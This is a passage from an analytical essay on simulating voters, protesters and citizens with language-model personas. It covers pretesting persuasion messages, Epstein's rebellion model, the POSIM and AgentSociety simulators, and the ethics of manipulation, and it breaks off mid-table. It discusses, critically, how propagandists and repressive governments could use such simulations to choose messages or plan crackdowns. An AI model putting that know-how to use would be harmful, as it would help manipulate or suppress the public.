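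The formula assumes that the messages are separate draws from the same bell curve. Ten rewordings of one slogan would differ less, so *s* would be smaller. It also assumes that the campaign would otherwise choose at random, which is probably fair even to professional strategists. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people's opinions of how persuasive a message is rarely match its measured effect. Asking personas which message they find more convincing, instead of measuring how much each one changes their views, may have the same problem.

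GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments can't be used as *r* in the formula, because *r* here is the correlation only among alternative messages with the same purpose. The lower correlations in the megastudies give a better estimate of *r*.

### How much real advertisements differ

The best figures for *s* come from Hewitt and colleagues, who analysed every test of a candidate's video advertisements that Swayable ran in 2018 and 2020. The archive holds 146 experiments, 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, but the archive is complete, so nobody could leave out the failures. The researchers used statistical methods to separate real differences between advertisements from sampling noise. The table uses the corrected figure for 2018 from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.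 The table's last three columns apply the formula to a choice among ten advertisements.

| Election | Average effect on vote choice | Spread (*s*) | Gain, simulator with *r* of 0.2 | Gain, simulator with *r* of 0.5 | Gain, survey with 2-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 | 0.43 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
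| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

In the presidential race even the poor simulator does better than the survey, because the survey's error of 2 points is much larger than the 0.3-point differences between advertisements. This comparison favors the simulator, since its errors may not shrink when the advertisements become more alike, and if they don't, its *r* also falls.

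The gains look larger as a share of the average effect. Across the three sets of elections, the spread was about half the average, so choosing the best of ten ads would win roughly 16 per cent more votes from the same airtime with an *r* of 0.2, and 39 per cent more with an *r* of 0.5. The effects of other kinds of message vary by a similar amount. Hewitt and colleagues mention a trial of 22 messages promoting flu vaccination, all of which worked, with effects between 1 and 3 points.

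All these effects were measured in people who had just watched an advertisement as part of a survey. The errata put survey effects at about 100 times the effects of the same advertising in the field. At that ratio, a gain of 0.23 points in a survey becomes 23 votes per million viewers in the field. The ratio is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would remain in real online advertising, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments with real campaigns and found that contact from a campaign almost never persuades a meaningful number of voters in American general elections.

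Hewitt and colleagues assume that the differences between advertisements' effects shrink in the same proportion as the average effect, but nobody has tested this. The advertisement that does best in a survey might also lose its effect faster than the others.

Their archive also gives a reason to expect a low *r* from simulators. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars and consultants think are persuasive, such as anger, attacks on the opponent, new facts and ordinary people as speakers. Only one of 39 comparisons held up across elections. Pushier advertisements did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, though not for vote choice. What worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. A language model has learned about persuasion largely from what people wrote about earlier campaigns, so it may have learned lessons that no longer hold, a problem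 that a new survey experiment avoids.

### Searching too hard

Since personas cost almost nothing, a campaign can try to compensate for a poor simulator by testing more messages. With *s* at 1 point and *r* at 0.2, going from 10 messages to 1,000 raises the gain from 0.31 points to 0.65, nearly as much as the smaller survey gives. But if the simulator's errors are unrelated to the true effects, an *r* of 0.2 means that scores vary five times as much as effects do. The winner among 1,000 messages will then look about 16 points better than average when it is really 0.65 points better.

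Ordinary errors of this kind only reduce the gain from testing more messages, but a few large errors can cancel it. Suppose that one message in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 30 points to its simulated score and nothing to its real effect. A campaign that tests ten messages will rarely test one of these messages, but a campaign that tests 10,000 will almost certainly test several, and one of them will get the highest simulated score.

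| Messages tested | Chance of at least one freak | Approximate expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.30 points |
| 100 | 10% | 0.45 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.27 points |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.30 points |

With 10,000 messages, the campaign is in effect choosing among about ten outliers. The outliers' real effects vary as much as those of other messages, so the campaign gains about as much as it would from testing ten messages. Without the outliers, it would gain 0.77 points.

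The numbers are invented, but blind spots like this exist. The personas that Moore and colleagues tested hardly responded to GPT-5's arguments but changed their beliefs enormously when a crude program repeated one sentence. Software that kept rewriting its messages to persuade those personas would end up repeating itself while its reported scores kept rising.

A safer plan is to use the simulator to make a shortlist and have real people choose from it. Suppose the simulator with an *r* of 0.2 and no freaks picks the ten drafts it rates highest out of 1,000, and the campaign then runs the $15,600 survey on those ten. The expected gain is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.69 for the same survey on ten random drafts. If a freak did reach the shortlist, it would have no special advantage in the survey. So a simulator far too weak to replace a survey could still add about half a point to the survey's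 expected gain, provided the 1,000 drafts really differ. A language model can write that many drafts in minutes, but they may all be variations on a few ideas.

### Who gains from cheaper tests

Hewitt and colleagues estimated how many votes a typical Senate campaign could gain by testing advertisements on real people. They assumed that television advertising costs $200 per vote gained and that each new advertisement costs $15,000 to make. Under those assumptions, a campaign should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements. A campaign with $1 million to spend would gain 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. With $5 million, it would gain 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it.

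If a free simulator ranked advertisements exactly as well as the surveys, the campaign could put some of its testing money back into airtime. Even if it moved all of that money, it could buy only 11 to 15 per cent more advertising. This would be a useful saving for a rich campaign but would add little to its power.

Candidates who can't afford surveys would gain proportionally more from simulated testing, but few votes in total. At $200 a vote, a local candidate with $50,000 for advertising can expect about 250 votes. Using a test with an *r* of 0.2 to choose the best of ten scripts would add about 40. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections, because a better advertisement is worth most to whoever can show it most often. Candidates with more money for advertising would keep that advantage even if simulation made testing free.

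### Secrecy, haste and places without pollsters

The formula leaves out several things that a persuader might value more than a fraction of a point, including secrecy. A survey experiment shows a draft to thousands of strangers, any of whom can photograph the screen. The British Treasury would not accept that risk for a measure that could move markets, and an army planning a deception may not either. For users who rule out survey experiments, the whole gain from testing on simulated people counts as uplift.

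How secret the tests stay depends on how much control the user has over the model. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and the public knows this because Anthropic, which makes Claude, published it. A service that wanted to keep its tests secret would have to run an open model on its own machines.

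The speed of simulated testing matters less than sellers suggest, because online panels of real people can now answer within an hour or a day. It matters mainly right after an unexpected event, such as an assassination or a bank failure, when the account that spreads in the first hours can be hard to displace.

In countries where nobody can run an honest poll, even an *r* of 0.2 would be much better than nothing, which helps to explain military interest. But the user would have no way to find out what *r* was, and it could be negative if the model's picture of the population is a caricature that real people resent. At −0.2, the top scorer among ten messages would do 0.31 points worse, on average, than one picked at random.

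### Getting the message seen

Testing a message on simulated people does not get real people to see it. Chen and colleagues built their research around this problem, which they describe as two steps in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. In December 2024 they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with participants that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A comparison group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both methods raised support by about 13 points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. In another experiment, on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

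Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot outside a survey, using an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. It reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person said more than one thing. Combining the recruitment costs with the survey results, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with the chatbot and $100 with video advertising.

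The comparison heavily favours the chatbot because it assumes that video keeps only 1 per cent of its survey effect in real life, the lowest figure any expert gave, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. At the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people are hard to reach than that chatbots are cheap.

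If AI persuaded far better than people do, these costs would matter less. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between language models and human persuaders, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nearly half of the participants came from Chen and colleagues' experiments. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. More capable models may not change the result quickly, however. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kobi Hackenburg and others that found diminishing returns from larger models in single political messages.

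Results also varied widely between the seven studies, apparently because of the model, the subject and whether the AI could hold a conversation. A pretest could detect such differences. Conversation is the most promising format for persuaders. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand of Cornell University discussed research in which conversational AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. But a chatbot may need pretests less than an advertisement does, because it can respond immediately to a real person's objections.

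Chatbots can also spread a claim to people who never saw the original. On 20 October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A propagandist who wants to know whether chatbots will repeat a story can test it on them directly, without simulating voters.

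### Propaganda that works without persuading

The gains described so far are all changes in votes or opinions. Warren, Linvill and Saucier argue in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026) that this is often the wrong measure. Earlier research compared people who saw Russian propaganda with similar people who didn't, and found no change in their attitudes or votes. But both groups are exposed to the same public conversation, which the propaganda may have changed for everyone. Politicians also respond to what their supporters seem to be talking about. A campaign could therefore influence policy by changing what people talk about, even if no voter believed its claims.

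The researchers tested part of this argument on Storm-1516, a campaign by Russian-aligned operators. Between July 2023 and December 2024, it released 11 invented stories about luxuries that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had previously mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together, for example, so they could follow each story by its keywords. They compared the weeks after each release with the four weeks before it.

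| Share of activity concerning the Zelenskyys | Before release | Change in week of release | Change in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X containing a story's keywords | about 0% | up 7.6 points | up 0.9 |
| Posts on X implying corruption | 10.2% | up 6.8 points | no clear change |
| Google searches for the story | 0.1% | up 5.3 points | up 2.5 |

The rise in posts about corruption shows that the stories added accusations instead of replacing older ones. Each rise was brief, and over all 78 weeks the 11 stories raised the share of corruption talk by about a tenth on average. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly, but posts that supported the corruption theme outnumbered posts that debunked it by more than 27 to 1.

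Some of the posts may have come from fake accounts, but removing the accounts with the fewest followers barely changed the results, and the Google searches suggest real curiosity. GPT-4o mini, which sorted the posts, agreed with human coders on 73 per cent of them. The evidence for an effect on policy is weaker. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene shared the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine, but she might well have opposed the aid anyway. Warren and colleagues measured a change in conversation, and the effect on politicians is a plausible inference from other research.

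Linvill described the aim in an interview for *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026): "you can change what people are talking about rather than what people think". For someone with that aim, *s* should measure differences in how much attention each story gets, and these seem to be large. A few of the 11 stories took up 10 or 20 per cent of the posts about Zelenskyy. The average was 7.6 per cent, and the reported margins of error imply a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. Some of that variation must come from the week's other news and from how hard the operators pushed each story, but choosing a good story probably matters more here than choosing a good advertisement does in an election.

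Predicting attention is a different task from predicting opinion. The simulated people would have to pass stories to one another as real users do, and small accidents early on can decide whether a story spreads. Operators like those behind Storm-1516 can also test stories more simply by publishing them. French investigators attributed at least 65 stories to the campaign over the 18 months, nearly one a week, and anyone could see within days which had caught on. The operators relied on paid influencers, Russian state media and invented news sites. One of these sites, DCWeekly, posed as an American outlet with fictional journalists and used AI to rewrite other people's articles, according to *Generative propaganda*. Neither that paper nor the French investigators' account mentions a simulated audience.

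Such a campaign loses very little when a story fails, so it would gain little from testing stories on simulated people first. Testing would be more useful to an operation that gets only one attempt, such as releasing a forged recording the night before an election.

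## Can responses to policing and policy be simulated?

Curfews, fines and riot police can coerce people, whereas advertising can only try to persuade them. Simulmatics tried to predict riots in the 1960s, but many later researchers have started from a far simpler model that Joshua Epstein published in *Modeling civil violence* in 2002.

### Epstein's model of rebellion

In Epstein's model, citizens and police officers move around a grid and follow fixed rules. Each citizen has a grievance against the government, *G*, calculated as

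*G* = *H* × (1 − *L*)

Here *H* is the hardship the citizen feels and *L* is the government's legitimacy in the public's eyes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When *L* is 1, hardship causes no grievance. Epstein's example is wartime London, where the Blitz did not turn people against the British government.

Each citizen then estimates the chance of arrest, *P*, from the number of officers (*C*) and rebels (*A*) within view:

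*P* = 1 − e^(−*k* × *C*/*A*)

Citizens count themselves among the rebels when they make this estimate, so *A* is at least 1. Epstein set *k* at 2.3, which makes the chance of arrest 90 per cent when one officer faces one rebel. Each citizen also has a level of risk aversion, *R*, between 0 and 1, and rebels if

*G* − *R* × *P* > *T*

where *T* is a small threshold, 0.1 in Epstein's runs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five people stand in a square where they can all see each other. Hardship is 0.8 for all of them and legitimacy is 0.5, so each has a grievance of 0.4 and rebels if *R* × *P* is below 0.3. They differ only in how much they dislike risk.

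| Person | Risk aversion | Rebels if the chance of arrest is below | Chance of arrest with one officer | Chance of arrest with two officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 75% | 68% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 60% | 54% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 46% | 44% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 38% | 37% | 99% |

With one officer in the square, person 1 rebels. That lowers the chance of arrest for person 2 to 68 per cent, which is low enough for person 2 to join, and so on until all five are rebelling. Adding a second officer keeps person 1 quiet, so the chance of arrest never falls for the others and nobody rebels.

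But if person 1's risk aversion were 0.34 instead of 0.32, one officer would have been enough. The outcome depends on a difference in temperament too small for any poll to detect. Epstein says he did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy. He drew each citizen's hardship and risk aversion at random and looked at what kinds of unrest the rules could produce.

Some of the results surprised Epstein. Citizens with a strong grievance stayed quiet when officers were near and rebelled once the officers had gone, although the model had no rule for deception. Legitimacy could fall from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps without an uprising, because the police arrested the boldest citizens one at a time, but a single drop from 0.9 to 0.7 caused an outburst. *Modeling Civil Violence* (Epstein, Steinbruner and Parker, 2001), an earlier version of the work, gradually withdrew the police instead of lowering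 legitimacy, and eventually one more small cut set off a rebellion.

They also modelled two hostile ethnic groups with peacekeepers between them, and ran the program 50 times for each size of force. Larger forces delayed genocide on average, but at almost every size, some runs ended in genocide within about 200 rounds. A single run could therefore have misled a planner about the effect of peacekeepers.

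Several of the rules amount to assumptions about policy. In the published runs, longer sentences don't deter anyone, prisoners leave jail as aggrieved as they entered, and officers never change sides. Later researchers have replaced some of these rules. In *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy*, officers defect when protesters make up a large enough share of the people around them. In *Control of complex systems with generalized embedding and empirical dynamic modeling*, government propaganda raises the threshold for rebellion.

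Researchers have compared some successors to Epstein's model with real data. According to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence*, Fonoberova and colleagues validated one against crime data from 5,660 American cities. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* describes another, by Braha, that reproduces the distribution of real episodes of unrest. These results show that simple rules can produce realistic patterns. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a particular city halved its police force, because quite different rules can produce the same pattern.

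### POSIM and anger on Weibo

Epstein's model can represent a curfew only as a change to a number or a rule. A language-model persona can respond to the wording of the order, for example by objecting that it exempts night workers but not carers.

In *POSIM*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) simulate public controversies on the Chinese social network Weibo to help with what they call governance. Users of the simulator can test an official statement, direct an influential account to respond to a post, or limit how far posts spread. The researchers work at the People's Liberation Army's Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, and a national defence science fund supported the research. They say the simulator is only for academic use.

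The team recreated three controversies from 2025, about a public figure's expensive earrings, a harassment case at Wuhan University and a restaurant chain accused of serving pre-prepared food. Each simulation had 1,530 to 1,987 digital twins built from real users' earlier posts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, updated each twin's beliefs and chose first a motive, then an action. To make the twins less reasonable than a chatbot, the researchers gave them personality types such as "anti-authority resentment" and prompted ordinary users to reason with common biases. This is a sensible way to reduce excessive politeness, but it brings back hand-written rules.

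The simulated rise and fall of activity correlated with the real record at 0.81, 0.75 and 0.73. A simple rule-based program without a language model scored 0.81, 0.68 and 0.66. The researchers also gave the simulator a timeline of the real news events. When they switched off the component that raises activity after each event, the correlation for the earrings fell from 0.81 to 0.24. The language model helped more with the tone of the posts than with their timing.

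They then tested three ways of calming the anger about the earrings. Without any intervention, 84.4 per cent of the simulated emotion was negative.

| Share of twins changed | More rational | More empathetic | Better at managing emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.7% negative | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| 60% | 75.3% | 80.6% | 64.4% |
| 100% | 57.1% | 87.8% | 57.2% |

Zhang and colleagues call the result in the middle column an "empathy paradox" because empathy made the mood worse. This happened only when they changed every twin, and even then anger was lower than with no intervention. They give no margin of error for these figures.

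A more basic problem is that the researchers made the twins rational or empathetic by directly rewriting their stored beliefs, which a government can't do to its citizens. The table therefore shows what might follow if a campaign succeeded completely, but not whether it would succeed. The team compared the simulation with Weibo only for the original controversies, and did not check any of the three interventions against real users.

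### AgentSociety's policy experiments

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader simulator from Tsinghua University, in which language-model agents work, shop, travel and talk to each other. Its experiments cover topics from censorship to hurricanes, and the evidence behind them varies widely.

One experiment concerned the "chained woman" of Xuzhou, whose case caused outrage across China in 2022. Hundreds of agents passed messages about it to each other while a language model checked for inflammatory content. Under one policy, the simulated platform suspended accounts that repeatedly shared such content, and under the other, it permanently cut the link between sender and recipient. Suspending accounts reduced the spread of messages and the strength of emotion more than cutting links did. Piao and colleagues note that inflammatory messages spread further than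 ordinary ones, as earlier research had found, but they did not compare either policy with the results of real suspensions.

In interviews, many agents said they had shared the messages out of sympathy or a duty to inform others, and some said they wanted institutions to respond. Less sharing still counted as success in the experiment. A government could use the same test to find the most efficient way to silence a justified complaint.

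Another experiment gave each agent in a simulated Texan population $1,000 a month without conditions. Spending rose and depression fell, which Piao and colleagues say resembles the result of a real trial in Texas. This is an easy test because it checks only the direction of the changes, and most people would guess that free money raises spending. The real result was also available beforehand, so it could have influenced the language model or the design of the experiment.

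The Hurricane Dorian comparison is better. The team simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, over nine days in 2019, gave them weather updates, and compared their daily trips with records of real movements. As the storm arrived, the share of agents travelling fell from 70–90 per cent to about 30 per cent, then recovered. Real trips followed a similar pattern, with some differences at the peak. The comparison provides evidence about behaviour rather than stated opinion, but it covers only one city and one storm.

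In the latest experiment, six research teams tried to make 200 simulated Beijing residents travel in greener ways. The teams could talk to residents, put up posters or make announcements to the whole city. All six reduced simulated emissions, and the teams that changed residents' attitudes most also tended to cut emissions most. No real residents took part. Li and Ji had found that simulated people act on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do, so the close link between attitudes and travel may come from the language model.

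### Car bans and crime

*From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to create digital twins of 514 Germans who had answered a survey in summer 2025. The twins rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would support a party that wanted to stop approving new combustion-engine cars from 2035. The simulation covered 16 quarters from the start of 2025. In each quarter, the twins saw the current level of support in their state and the country, then answered again.

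Support rose even when nothing happened. With German prompts and neutrally worded summaries, most twins who had started in the middle of the scale finished at 6. With English prompts and equally neutral summaries, they spread out between 4 and 6. One twin stayed at 6 when the English summary emphasised the environment, but dropped to 4 when it was neutral. The twins saw what others thought in each round, so the drift looks like the excessive conformity that Proma and colleagues found.

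Only the starting answers came from real people. Torkayesh and colleagues present the rest as a demonstration of the method and didn't compare the simulated changes with later opinion. Seven of the 16 quarters had passed by December 2026, so a second survey of the same 514 people could now test the simulated changes for that period.

Simulating crime with language models is less advanced. *PAVE* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied how agents cooperate and form shared conventions, and less often when and why they break rules. The training that makes chatbots polite and law-abiding is an obvious obstacle. If that training stops a persona from shoplifting, any security measure tested on it will look effective.

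POSIM, AgentSociety and the German study are research projects, and none is evidence that a police force, interior ministry or border agency has tested a measure on simulated citizens. Official funding isn't evidence of use either. The US Air Force, for example, sponsored *Model reduction for agent-based social simulation* (Kevrekidis, Zou and colleagues, 2012), a mathematical study of a civil-violence model. An agency that ran such tests could keep them private.

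### Why these simulations are hard to check

Police can't handle the same march in two ways and compare the results, whereas a campaign can test two messages on two halves of a sample. If police use force and the evening ends quietly, nobody knows whether it would have ended quietly without it. Similarly, researchers could compare the simulations of China's 2018 tax cut with what the households spent that year, but not with what they would have spent without the cut.

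People also change their behaviour to evade enforcement. Suppose 90 of 100 smugglers used road A last year and 10 used road B. A simulation that reproduces those choices perfectly will predict that a checkpoint on road A catches 90 of them. But once the smugglers learn about the checkpoint, 80 of the 90 switch to road B, and it catches only 10. Patients who receive a vaccination reminder have no such reason to outwit the sender. The simulated citizens in Epstein's model respond to the officers they can see, but they move at random and never learn where the police usually stand.

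Fear distorts the data used to build simulated people. If 30 per cent of a population opposes the government and two-thirds of those opponents hide it, an honest survey will find 10 per cent. A simulation that matches the survey exactly will undercount the people who might join an uprising by 20 percentage points. Social media data has the same gap, and it also lacks any posts that censors deleted before researchers collected them. No fixed correction can repair this, because people may stop hiding their opposition when they see others speak out. In Epstein's terms, the hidden opponents matter most when the chance of arrest falls.

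Crime records have a different flaw, because they partly reflect where the police were looking. Two districts might each have 1,000 drug offences, but police who patrol the first more heavily might record 400 there and only 100 in the second. A simulation fitted to these records will make residents of the first district four times as likely to offend. If the police respond by moving more patrols there, the next year's records will seem to confirm the simulation. The same feedback loop affects predictive policing, which some laws now restrict. The flaw matters less for murder, which is usually discovered wherever it happens, so a match with crime data is stronger evidence that a simulation is accurate for some offences than for others.

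A simulation of unrest must also predict who will turn up. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in an online controversy come and go, and nobody can observe how their views change between posts. A simulator has to invent those changes or take information about who took part from the real record, which reveals part of the future it is meant to predict. The researchers built an alternative that also predicts who will participate. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, its mismatch with real attitudes was about 50 per cent larger when the possible participants came from a general pool instead of from the event itself. POSIM's twins all represented people who had joined the real controversies. Police planning for next month's march would not have that advantage.

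A government can check a simulation of a new benefit by first trying the benefit in ten towns. It won't run such a trial for a crackdown or an emergency law. In those cases, officials can at most write down the forecast and what would count as a failure before the event, and build up a track record over many events.

### Help for repression, and false authority

Even Epstein's simple model contains lessons for an authoritarian government. Its uprisings start where a few bold citizens gather, so curfews and early arrests prevent them. Releasing bad news slowly is also safer than releasing it suddenly. Political police already knew this, but a faithful simulation of a particular city would add details they lack, such as which neighbourhood would rise first and how few officers would keep it quiet. It might also show that a concession would work better than force, since raising the government's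 legitimacy calms Epstein's citizens too, but the government chooses which options to test and might not test that one.

A simulation that doesn't work can still help officials promote a policy. A ministry that wanted to show that the public would come to accept a ban on combustion engines could run the German twins for 16 rounds, prompting them in whichever language produced more support, and publish the result. Opponents would have to dispute a chart based on 514 real citizens, and most would not know that support rises in this simulation even when nothing happens.

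Later events may not expose the mistake. Suppose a police chief sends 2,000 officers to a march because a simulation showed a riot. If the march is peaceful, the chief can credit the officers. If it turns violent, the chief can say the simulation was right and 2,000 officers were too few. Marchers who believe the officers provoked the violence have no way to prove it. Epstein's model can't support their claim either, because in it more police always raise the chance of arrest and never increase grievance.

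### Evacuation, health and benefits

Despite these worries, public planners have a serious case for simulation. They can't set fire to a stadium to see how the crowd leaves, or release a virus to compare two quarantine rules. They can run trials of benefits, but according to *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (2025), experiments with a universal basic income have cost billions of dollars and taken decades. Without a simulation, officials still have to make assumptions about how people will behave, and they may never write them down.

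The reply is strongest for evacuation. People fleeing a fire or a hurricane share the planner's goal, so they have little reason to hide their intentions or defeat the plan. The storm's course doesn't depend on the county's simulation. Hurricanes also return every year, so planners can repeatedly compare forecasts with people's real movements, as Piao and colleagues did for Dorian.

Planners may not need language models, since engineers simulated crowds and traffic with explicit rules long before ChatGPT, and a safety inspector can read those rules. Personas are more useful where the wording of an instruction matters, for example in predicting whether people will obey an evacuation order that tells them to abandon their pets. Planners could test both methods on past evacuations and keep the simpler, rule-based one if it does as well.

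Health and benefits policies are less clearly separate from policing. A quarantine works partly through fines, and people who break it will hide that they did. A benefits office may use a simulation to find out why eligible families don't apply, then use the same one to decide which claimants to investigate for fraud. Good results for the first purpose would not show that the simulation is reliable for the second, because claimants under investigation would have reasons to hide information and adapt.

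## Is it wrong to test on simulated citizens even when it works?

Most doubts about simulated voters, marchers and benefit claimants are about whether the simulations are accurate. But even if a simulation correctly predicts how people will respond, and its user gets the result they wanted, someone might still object that the chosen message manipulates people, that nobody asked people's permission to simulate them, or that officials have used a model in place of citizens. The personas presumably feel nothing, so anyone who raises one of these objections has to show how the practice wrongs real people.

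### Manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that shoppers stay out longer in summer, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they can weigh what she says and refuse. If she threatens to sack them, she is coercing them, because they have only one acceptable option, though they understand what they are doing and why. If she makes the threat without the power to carry it out, she is manipulating them. On this account, a government that tests two openly announced fines is preparing to coerce people, not to manipulate them.

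A manipulator can use a true statement to exploit a bias or a fear. Susser and colleagues look for three features in a manipulative practice: it is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it targets particular people. Only the first is strictly necessary, but targeting makes the practice more worrying because it lets the manipulator fit the message to a person's own weakness.

Applied to pretests, the objection runs:

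1. A pretest picks the message with the largest predicted effect, whatever causes that effect.
2. The people who receive the message can't see why the sender picked it.
3. Influence that people can't see takes the decision partly out of their hands.

*Conclusion:* a sender who picks messages this way manipulates people, even if every word is true.

Suppose a health service wants more people over 65 to get a flu vaccine and tests three messages on an accurate simulation.

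| Message | Rise in bookings |
|---|---|
| A leaflet on the risks of flu, the vaccine's benefits and side effects, and how to book | 3 points |
| A leaflet that lists only the benefits, all of them true | 5 points |
| A letter to people who live alone, saying that they could lie ill for days before anyone finds them | 8 points |

The clear leaflet is persuasion. Susser and colleagues say the same of nutrition labels, which give people information they can use and have an obvious purpose. Testing ten drafts of the leaflet to find the clearest doesn't make it any less persuasion.

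Whether the one-sided leaflet is manipulative depends on who sends it. Readers expect a vaccine manufacturer to leave out the drawbacks, but they assume a health service would mention them. Susser and colleagues think people can make competent choices without knowing everything that affects them, because they can rely on such assumptions. An influence is hidden when it makes those assumptions false. Susser and colleagues are wary even of Minnesota's true announcement that 90 per cent of its citizens pay their taxes, because the state may have concealed that it was trying to get the other 10 per cent to pay.

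A true statement can also mislead through its framing. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a doctor who doesn't want to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90 per cent do, and she turns it down. A simulation that compared the two wordings would show him which one to use.

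On this account, fear alone doesn't make a message manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets would have to explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues say it wouldn't, because smokers understand roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden.

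The letter to people who live alone is harder to defend. Its reader can see that it is frightening, but she can't see that the service sent it to her because a simulation showed that lonely people give in to this fear. Susser and colleagues would probably call it manipulative. They call Cambridge Analytica, which said it targeted voters' "inner demons", manipulative too, and their judgment doesn't depend on how many votes the company changed.

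Defenders can challenge each premise of the objection. The user decides what a pretest scores, so it need not pick whatever has the largest effect. The health service could choose the leaflet that leaves the most personas able to name the side effects. It could also ask personas to estimate their risk after reading. If the true chance of a hospital stay is 1 in 200 and personas who read the letter put it at 1 in 10, the letter works partly by misleading them. This check would miss a letter that left the estimate accurate and worked entirely by appealing to readers' loneliness.

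People also can't see why a sender picked a message, but often this doesn't matter. The clear leaflet is just as open if the service never mentions the simulation. A better test is whether the message would still work if readers knew why it was chosen. The leaflet would, but the letter might not if it began by explaining that people who live alone find it the hardest to ignore.

Philosophers disagree most about the claim that manipulation has to be hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this criterion includes many harmless influences and leaves out some important forms of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as forms of manipulation that are hard not to notice. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, repeats the case of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit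 New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She knows what he is doing, but cancels the trip out of guilt. Susser and colleagues reply that the person in such a case either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or could resist and simply acted on bad reasons.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he renames this the indifference view, because manipulators often plan with great care but are indifferent to whether their method shows the other person any reasons. This view fits pretesting better than that of Susser and colleagues, who count an influence as manipulation only if it is intentionally concealed. A service that sends the highest-scoring of 1,000 messages without asking why it scored highest hasn't tried to conceal anything, but on Klenk's view its indifference is enough to make the influence manipulative.

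His view also implies that a lot of ordinary advertising is wrong, which some readers will think too strict. Susser and colleagues use a different definition but partly agree, arguing that society has tolerated some manipulative advertising for too long.

Another defence is that every letter affects its readers' feelings somehow, so the sender may as well choose the effect. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a passenger on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

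A stronger defence is that vaccination does good. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified, for example to save a kidnapping victim, but say that it still does harm that must be weighed against the benefits. A health service could reasonably decide that the frightening letter is worth sending in a deadly epidemic but not in an ordinary winter. The objection therefore applies to particular messages and ways of choosing them, but not to much of pretesting.

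### Consent

The objection from consent doesn't depend on what the user does with the results:

1. People are entitled to some control over how others use information about them.
2. A simulation can reveal their likely answers without their agreement.
3. Taking that control away wrongs people even if nothing happens to them afterwards.

*Conclusion:* simulating people without their agreement wrongs them, even if nobody ever contacts them.

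How convincing this is depends on what the simulation is built from.

| Method | What the person agreed to | What the user learns | Whom it wrongs if no contact follows |
|---|---|---|---|
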